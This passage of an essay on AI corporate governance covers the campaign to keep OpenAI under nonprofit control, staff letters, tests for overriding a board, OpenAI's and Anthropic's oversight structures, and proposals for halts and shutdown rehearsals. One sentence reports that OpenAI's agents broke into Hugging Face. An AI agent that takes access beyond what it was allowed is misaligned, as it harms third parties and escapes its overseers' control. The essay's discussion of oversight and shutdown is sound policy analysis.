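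They also pointed out that the attorneys general would lose their power over the business. Only shareholders could sue the new corporation's directors for getting the balance between profit and public benefit wrong, and shareholders would mostly want more profit.

The signatories asked the attorneys general to remove any OpenAI director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring, and to make sure that the board had independent members, staff, a budget and prompt answers from management. The board had lacked most of these things in November 2023, so the signatories were using outside pressure to strengthen it.

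On 5 May, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control (OpenAI, 2025). The nonprofit would control the new public benefit corporation and own a large share of it. The campaigners had also asked OpenAI to keep its profit caps, but Altman told staff that the company would replace them with ordinary stock.

### Legal power and publicity

OpenAI said it had made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. This diplomatic wording doesn't show which of them influenced the decision.

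The timing suggests that the attorneys general brought about OpenAI's reversal. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), Jennings started her review more than a year before approving the final arrangement in late October 2025, so she was already examining the plan months before the open letter. Her office credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Elected officials like to take credit, but OpenAI's later conduct supports the claim.

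Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers were still arguing to Bonta's office that a petition urging him to act had no factual or legal basis and echoed competitors "who stand to gain from its downfall" (OpenAI, 2025). Obsolete's *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* reported that the lawyers' letter ran to 13 pages and that the two officials could still block the revised plan. OpenAI clearly saw the matter as unresolved and as more than a public-relations problem.

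The open letter could not stop the restructuring, but its publicity may have made it awkward for two elected attorneys general to approve the plan quietly. The letter also gave both of them a legal argument they could use. Correspondence between OpenAI and the two offices from before April 2025 would help to show how much the letter mattered. If Jennings and Bonta had already objected to the loss of nonprofit control, it probably added little. Musk's lawsuit, also under way by then, is another possible cause.

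Giving way also turned out to cost OpenAI little money. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, reaffirmed that it would invest up to $30 billion even though the nonprofit would stay in control, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). The open letter had complained that OpenAI never explained why it had to end nonprofit control to simplify its finances, and SoftBank's decision suggests that this was unnecessary.

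The reversal was therefore mostly an ordinary legal check rather than an override, because the attorneys general had a formal say in what the charity did with its control of the business. The campaigners, who had no such right, focused on persuading people who did.

### Staff who wanted more restraint

OpenAI's staff have also used their influence to restrain the company. In May 2026 employees objected to its links with Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), to which Brockman and his wife had given $25 million. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees pressed Chris Lehane, by then OpenAI's head of global affairs, at a tense meeting. On 1 June OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the committee. But one of the committee's operatives had described OpenAI as a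 "corporate funder" with "a say", so the staff's pressure may have led to a public statement but changed little else.

Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues that we need more of this kind of pressure. He thinks staff objections, investigative journalism and public outrage work faster than legislation, and that they work partly because AI companies are afraid of losing staff and potential hires. The same dependence on staff defeated OpenAI's board. Wiblin is probably right that such pressure can do good, but its speed also made November 2023 go badly, because hardly anyone had time to find out what had happened.

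The largest public letter from AI companies' staff contained no threat. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist.

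The letter's signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) described these as tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the request by describing the letter as a call for the US government to slow AI down.

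OpenAI welcomed the letter. In a statement that Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. A company risks little by saying that without giving a date. Altman went a bit further on a podcast, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

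Axios' headline also explains why the staff wrote to the government and not to their own boards. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on, no matter what the others do. A staff revolt could force one company to slow down while its rivals kept going, but a government could require all the companies in its country to slow down together and could negotiate with other governments about companies elsewhere.

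This case shows that the people who can stop a board from acting can also ask for outside control over their own employers. Nobody overrode a board, and it was hardly a revolt against management, since Amodei was among the signatories.

### Four tests of a legitimate override

We need to judge whether an override is legitimate by tests that people could apply at the time, rather than by how it turned out. The people involved have to decide before they know the outcome, and they often still disagree afterwards.

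One question is whether the objectors heard the truth. A large number of objectors means little unless they understood what they were objecting to. If they acted on a false story, their number mostly reflects how far the story spread. Every dispute involves some exaggeration, so it makes sense to ask only about falsehoods and omissions that could have changed people's minds.

It also matters whether anyone represented the people whom the decision would affect. Those who can pressure a board will protect their own interests, and may harm people who can't. A strike that raises wages by lowering safety standards may have every worker's support and still be unfair to customers. Nobody can fully represent humanity, let alone people who haven't been born, but an elected official or an independent trustee comes closer than an investor does.

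A third test is whether the outsiders used a lawful channel, meaning a procedure that puts the decision to someone with the right to make it. Resigning is lawful, but it is not a channel in this sense. Courts and regulators are slower than a revolt, but they can demand documents and hear both sides, and their decisions can usually be appealed. This test shouldn't be decisive on its own, because a suitable channel may not exist or may take too long.

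Finally, we can ask whether the result of overruling the board can be undone. People under pressure make mistakes, so they should prefer the option that leaves room to correct them. We have to ask the same question about leaving the board's decision in place, because that can also be irreversible.

| Test | November 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did people hear the truth? | Mostly not. The board withheld its case, and some staff reportedly heard talk of a coup | Largely. Named critics published a detailed argument, and OpenAI could answer it |
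| Did anyone represent those affected? | Staff and investors had plenty of influence. Only the board represented the public, and it lost | Elected officials acted for the public, though only two states had elected them |
| Did the outsiders use a lawful channel? | No | Yes |
| Can the result be undone? | On paper, but not easily in practice | Yes. The nonprofit could still give up control later |

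The outside pressure in May 2025 does better on every test than the pressure in November 2023, but the earlier failures were not simply the staff's fault. The directors caused much of the failure on the truth test themselves. They refused to explain their decision, so they had little right to complain that the people opposing it were badly informed. No lawful channel could have settled the matter within days, either. Jennings took more than a year to review the restructuring, and OpenAI might not have lasted a month without its staff.

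Reversibility is the most debatable entry. Altman's return kept OpenAI together, whereas a mass move to Microsoft would have been very hard to reverse, which counts in the staff's favour. The new board could also have dismissed Altman again, but that power was weaker than before because everyone had just seen what happened to the previous board when it dismissed him.

The staff could have demanded something better without giving up on Altman. They might have asked for his temporary return under directors neither side had chosen, and for an investigation that ended in a published report. They got an investigation but no published report. I don't think their revolt was illegitimate in every respect, but it gave people outside OpenAI little reason to trust the result.

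### If the staff had demanded a halt

Sympathy may have influenced these verdicts. People who worry about AI tend to regret the staff's victory in 2023 and welcome the campaigners' in 2025, and they could have chosen tests that produce those answers. One way to check is to imagine the same case with a different staff demand.

In a hypothetical case, 745 of 770 employees sign a letter threatening to leave unless the board halts a system they believe is dangerous. The board has considered the question and refuses. These staff have no more formal authority than OpenAI's staff had in 2023, and colleagues put the same pressure on one another to sign. Anyone who condemned the 2023 letter because employees have no right to dictate to a board should condemn this one too, and anyone who thinks staff may withhold their labour for any cause should accept both. Someone who approves of the halt but condemns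 Altman's reinstatement has to identify a relevant difference between the cases or admit to judging by the outcome.

There are two such differences, and neither depends on knowing how things turn out. A board can usually lift a halt next month, but it can't take back a model that others have copied or undo harm a model has done. The halt is therefore the more reversible choice, although it may delay a medical discovery until it is too late for some patients, or give a rival time to get ahead.

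Employees with shares would probably also lose money if their company stopped selling its best product, so they are less likely to demand a halt without a good reason. They may risk their jobs as well. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's recent dismissals show the danger of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. If staff would demand a halt in 60 per cent of the cases where a system is dangerous and 10 per cent of those where it isn't, their letter should raise an even chance of danger to about 86 per cent (0.30 ÷ 0.35). These percentages are invented, like the earlier ones, and employees who all read the same alarming memo could all be wrong.

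Suppose the organisers faked the evidence of danger. A reader who wants the halt and still approves is judging by the outcome rather than the method. I suspect most people would stop approving if the system turned out to be safe, but would be much more forgiving if it really was dangerous. That would mean they judge partly by the outcome, which is understandable but risky, because it encourages anyone who feels sure of a danger to lie about it.

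A threat to quit over safety would be less effective than the threat to quit in 2023. Employees who wanted Altman back could credibly say they would keep building AI with him at Microsoft, but people who think a system is too dangerous to build can't credibly threaten to build it somewhere else. They could still stop a training run by leaving, but a company needs far fewer people to release a model it has already finished.

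Real letters of this kind have been milder. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed one called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

Staff whose board refused to halt a dangerous system would do better to take their evidence to someone with the legal power to stop it, if such a person exists. Wiblin criticises a leaked draft of a federal law that Anthropic had circulated. It would require the Commerce Secretary to approve each request to halt a model's training and to prove an imminent risk to a court in Washington. Each order would expire after 45 days, and states would lose their own power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic might reply that courts should check such a drastic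 power, but the harder it is for officials to act in time, the better the excuse staff will have for overruling the board themselves.

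## Arrangements meant to make a board's decision hold

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had little power over the company beyond dismissing Altman. A committee of the nonprofit can now order the company to hold back a dangerous model without dismissing him. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake choose most of the directors. Neither arrangement has yet faced a revolt like the one in 2023, so we can only infer from the rules how each would hold up.

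### OpenAI's committee can halt a release

OpenAI accepted most of its current rules in a memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025, after the campaign to keep the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them.

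This power comes from a special class of shares, which the Foundation can keep for as long as it likes. The Foundation also owns 26 per cent of the company's stock, but that percentage measures its financial stake, and an ordinary investor with the same percentage could not choose the whole board. A nonprofit scholar writing in The Conversation treats the figure as a measure of control, and argues that the Foundation has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

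Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the 2025 open letter, found a more serious gap in that the Foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive. Anyone else who holds that right could dismiss directors for supporting a halt, although the Foundation would choose their replacements.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". They must therefore disregard an investor's complaint that a halt has cost him money.

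Management still decides first. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee can object only if it knows enough. Its chair receives everything management regularly gives OpenAI Group's board, plus any other safety information that board gets, so he may learn little if management tells the board little.

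### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined it in September 2026. Both can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who would serve only on its own board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of that year, points out that the Foundation appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, and calls this the bare minimum.

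Christiano was an uncomfortable choice, though. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He also said that the other committee members, the board and the company's leaders were taking the issues seriously. He could plausibly vote for a halt, but he and Kolter have only two of the Foundation's 11 votes.

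The Foundation's board granted the committee its authority by a written resolution in September 2024. The memorandum requires the board to tell the attorney general before making material changes to that authority, but not to get his permission. Under the memorandum, the committee also keeps its power to halt releases, so abolishing that power would probably breach the agreement, but appointing more cautious or more compliant members might not.

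Critics also object to the directors' outside interests. According to the Report Card, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. OpenAI's founders once barred directors with a financial stake from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. A director whose other company sells to OpenAI has a similar conflict, though none of these interests proves that a director would vote against a halt.

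Ellen Aprill, one of the lawyers who traced OpenAI's earlier structure, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the original plan, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She worries about directors who sit on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

As far as the memorandum shows, OpenAI's answer is that most of OpenAI Group's directors will be independent of management, and that directors who sit on both boards will take yearly training in their duties to the mission. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer will give the training. OpenAI had already assured California in May 2025 that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

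OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the filing for 2024 left out "safely". The scholar in The Conversation thinks this will make it hard to hold the directors accountable for safety. The omission matters less because the memorandum has a separate rule for safety decisions. Even so, a director could argue that releasing a risky model serves a mission of benefiting humanity, which would have been harder to argue under the old wording.

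Critics also doubt that a handful of part-time directors have the resources to supervise OpenAI's safety work. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must lend the Foundation the staff, research and models that it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Kolter's committee could therefore have a substantial staff if the board asked for one. The Report Card claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but the terms are looser than that.

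### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a public benefit corporation's directors may balance profit against the public interest, but only the stockholders can hold them to account for how they do it. It therefore created a trust to choose directors.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, divides the voting power among five classes of shares.

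| Class | Who holds it | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Power to elect and remove a majority of the directors |
| F | A company that the seven founders control | 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share on general matters |
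| N | Mostly strategic business partners | No votes, except where the law requires them |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, says the trust gained its majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its other appointees on the board that autumn were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

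The trust is meant to have five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either protect the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

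The trust cannot itself stop a model, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, either. It can only elect directors who might do these things. Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that required management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan and Liddell. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

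Amodei shares control of the founders' 50.1 per cent with the six other founders. Each has one vote on how to use it, and a majority normally decides. If they can't reach a majority, their share generally follows the Class A shareholders' vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which examined the final prospectus.

The founders' power can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back their special share without paying for it. Class A shareholders would then elect the minority of directors, and the trust would keep its majority.

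### Whether shareholders can still undo the trust

Critics once suspected that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had no real power, because investors could abolish it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, in the early years, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, as "a kind of failsafe". A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, concluded that the trustees might have to keep investors happy for the trust to survive.

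The criticism was still current in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) covered an academic paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. In the forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, published in early October, loops (2026) found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation, which required the trust's consent to convert its special share into ordinary stock. The writer inferred that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

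The terms for the share sale address part of the criticism by limiting outside investors to 49.9 per cent of general votes, too few to win any ordinary vote against the founders. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees join them, so the trustees can still lose their power without agreeing to it.

Anthropic's founders and staff resemble the alliance that defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to leave. They could apparently do something similar by voting, which would be a lawful check and not an override.

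Whether this is better than leaving the power with investors depends on what the founders and staff care about. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so they have less to gain from a high share price than most founders do. They also left OpenAI together and have worked as a group since, which makes them harder for investors to pressure and probably also less likely to turn against one of their own.

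### A halt under pressure

Suppose that each company is about to release its best model when the people with authority over safety conclude that criminals could use it to shut down hospitals. They order a halt before anyone has been hurt. The chief executive objects, most of the staff threaten to leave, a rival offers them all jobs, and investors withhold money.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can itself order a halt to a model's release, and its authority to do so is clear. But that is the strongest measure in the memorandum, so management could argue that the committee has no power to withdraw a model already on sale or to stop a training run. The committee could reply that it oversees both "development and deployment", and a court might have to decide who is right.

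Anthropic's trustees can't give such an order, but its directors can, by a majority vote. If all four of the trust's directors agree, they outvote the other three. However, one of the four seats was vacant in early October. Under the rules that loops described, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so Amodei would have decided a three-to-three vote. If the seat is still empty, filling it would be the easiest improvement either company could make.

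Altman's objection would not cancel the committee's order, but the committee can't dismiss him if he stalls or goes ahead anyway. OpenAI Group's board can, and if it refuses, the Foundation can replace the board's members. That takes six of the Foundation's 11 votes if everyone takes part, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine directors. Those nine, including Altman, also sit on the board they would be disciplining. California's attorney general could also ask a court in San Francisco to enforce the memorandum, but the committee might not have time to wait for that.

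Amodei's objection would probably be personally harder to overcome but legally easier. His sister Daniela is the company's president and chairs its board, and the other founders have worked with him for years. But four directors could dismiss him, and the trust could replace any of them who wavered. The founders' 50.1 per cent would not protect him directly, because it lets them elect only the other three directors. Their best lawful response would be to ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

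The rules matter much less once staff threaten to leave. OpenAI's employees have no vote, and nothing in the memorandum could make them stay. Anthropic's employees can vote on certain matters, which might give angry employees a way to protest without resigning, but they could still resign.

The committee would still be in a stronger position than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. Dismissing Altman achieved nothing once the staff seemed likely to leave with him, whereas a halt keeps the model off the market even if every engineer resigns. The staff would also know what the dispute was about if the committee told them.

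A rival's job offer would weaken the halt if it let the engineers continue the same work there. Both companies are based in California, which generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. The engineers could take their skills but not the model, so they would have to rebuild it. That might take a year, or hardly any time if the rival already had a licence to the technology, as Microsoft did in 2023. No rule inside either company can stop a rival from releasing something just as dangerous.

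OpenAI's rules limit what investors can do through formal channels. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval to sell its main assets or to create most kinds of shares that could vote on directors. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a material reduction in its own rights. Delaware will also get advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

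But investors can decline to buy OpenAI's shares. An expert told Fortune that if the company struggled to go public at a reasonable valuation because of its structure, he wouldn't be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, so investors who wanted to end it would need a public official's consent.

Anthropic could hold out for longer. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Public shareholders who sell in protest sell to other investors, so the company loses no cash. But a lower share price makes the staff poorer, which gives them another reason to oppose the halt. Anthropic had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, roughly six times its cash, so in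 a long dispute its suppliers might have more power over it than its shareholders would.

OpenAI's overseers therefore have a clearer right than Anthropic's to order the halt, but they would struggle to find the votes to back it up against Altman. Anthropic's overseers have the votes if every seat is full, but they could lose them to the founders and employees. Both groups would need people outside the boardroom to accept the decision.

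### Reducing the cost of standing firm

An overseer can resist pressure without eliminating it. In an earlier example, directors valued a dismissal at 10 and gave way when a revolt raised its downside from 3 to 15. If preparation had cut that downside by 6, to 9, they would have kept to their decision. Each remedy below weakens one source of pressure, and a board may need several.

Steve Newman ended his Second Thoughts post with several proposals, including unambiguous criteria for shutting a system down, though he admitted that these would be difficult to write. Criteria that a company publishes in advance make it harder to accuse the board of acting on a whim. They would also help counter the endless requests for one more day of analysis that Newman worried about.

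Nobody can list every danger in advance, so OpenAI's memorandum lets the committee halt a model even if it has passed every threshold. That discretion is valuable, but the committee can't defend such a halt by pointing to a rule, so it has to defend it with reasons. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, but doesn't require anyone to explain a halt.

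A sensible rule would require whoever orders a halt to publish the main reasons the same day, leaving out details that would help an attacker or expose a source. It would address the problem OpenAI's directors created for themselves in 2023 by explaining so little. It wouldn't persuade people who had read the reasons and thought the danger was remote.

A board with a successor ready has less to fear from a chief executive's objection. The boards of the University of Virginia and OpenAI both chose interim leaders who would not carry the decision through, so naming a successor isn't enough. The directors need to ask the candidate privately, before any crisis, whether he or she would keep a profitable product off the market while colleagues were resigning. Asking is risky because the candidate may tell the chief executive. At Anthropic, the most obvious successors are Amodei's co-founders, who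 would be credible with the staff but might well share his objection.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

Newman also proposed that companies build systems they can switch off quickly, cleanly and everywhere, and that they rehearse doing so. A rehearsal would show whether the off switch works and which other companies run copies. It would also help the board resist pressure, because customers who had got through a two-hour interruption would find it harder to claim that a longer one would ruin them.

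Some customers would find that they can't cope with a shutdown, which is why Newman wanted developers to warn everyone that any advanced AI might be turned off and should not run critical systems. He also argued against letting too much of the economy depend on one design. Under both proposals, customers would lose less from a shutdown and so do less to prevent one. But companies would have to discourage their best customers from relying on their products, which few will do voluntarily.

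A more modest arrangement is for a company to keep an older, safer model ready to take over. A hospital would have less reason to oppose a halt if its software switched to last year's model instead of stopping. Many users who had wanted GPT-4o back had evidently moved on to newer models by the time OpenAI retired it.

### Decision-makers with nothing to gain

Letting people with no financial stake make the decision removes the simplest reason to give way. Anthropic does this with its trustees, and OpenAI could do more of it. The scholar in The Conversation describes two organisations that separated ownership from the business more fully. When the Californian health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80 per cent of its equity to an independent foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer, a newspaper, has been a public benefit corporation since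 2016 and belongs to a nonprofit institute.

But owning no shares did not protect OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, when the staff threatened to leave. Overseers with no financial stake also tend to be outsiders who know less than management, so the trustees and Kolter's committee need information that doesn't come from management at least as much as they need independence.

### Outside auditors

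Outside auditors raise the chance that a board learns of a danger before management has decided what to tell it, though auditors don't stop anything themselves. An auditor's report could also persuade staff who would think a hostile director was exaggerating the same danger. Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and audits are one way to verify them.

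In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that dislikes an audit can therefore leave just when the auditor has found something, though leaving may hurt its reputation. Illinois's audit law is a better model in that respect, because companies can't withdraw from it. OpenAI itself urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI law with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to the Report Card.

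An auditor that the company chooses and pays has an incentive to please it to keep the contract. The 2025 memorandum avoids this problem for changes of control and similar transactions. When the Foundation proposes one, California's attorney general can hire experts of his own choice at the Foundation's expense. Extending that right to safety decisions would give the committee and the public advice from people who don't depend on OpenAI for future work.

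### A public body that can order a halt

Only a government can do much about a rival that offers jobs to a company's staff. If a regulator can halt the same kind of system at every company in the country, staff who resign can't rebuild it at another domestic company, and investors can't move their money to one that will build it. Anthropic's position shows why this matters. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

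Newman wanted to give the power to a body "isolated from outside pressure". He compared it to the range safety officer at a rocket launch, who decides whether to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. The officer did not build the rocket and can follow criteria that the launch team knew in advance. The comparison makes the body's job look somewhat easier than it is, because a rocket heading for a town is easier to recognise than a model that might help somebody attack a hospital a year later.

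Public authorities already have some legal power over these companies. California's attorney general can enforce the memorandum, and his office is investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, the Report Card notes. Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their safety incidents. But investigations mostly come after the harm, and none of these powers gives authorities a general right to halt a model immediately.

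People can also put pressure on a public body. The attorneys general are elected, and according to the memorandum, OpenAI brings California thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year. Trump has spent more than a year trying to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve. An official who halted the country's most popular chatbot might hear from the White House and several million users the same day.

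The best protection seems to be the kind that has kept Lisa Cook in office: a fixed term, a legal bar on dismissal without cause, and a court willing to enforce it. The law would also have to settle whether a model stays on while a halt is disputed in court. The model stays off if the halt takes effect at once and the company must persuade a judge to lift it, but it keeps running if the official must win in court first, as under the draft federal law that Anthropic had circulated. An immediate halt will sometimes keep a safe and useful model from people who need it. They would be entitled to a quick hearing, and to compensation if the official had no reasonable grounds, but neither requires the model to stay on before the judge rules.
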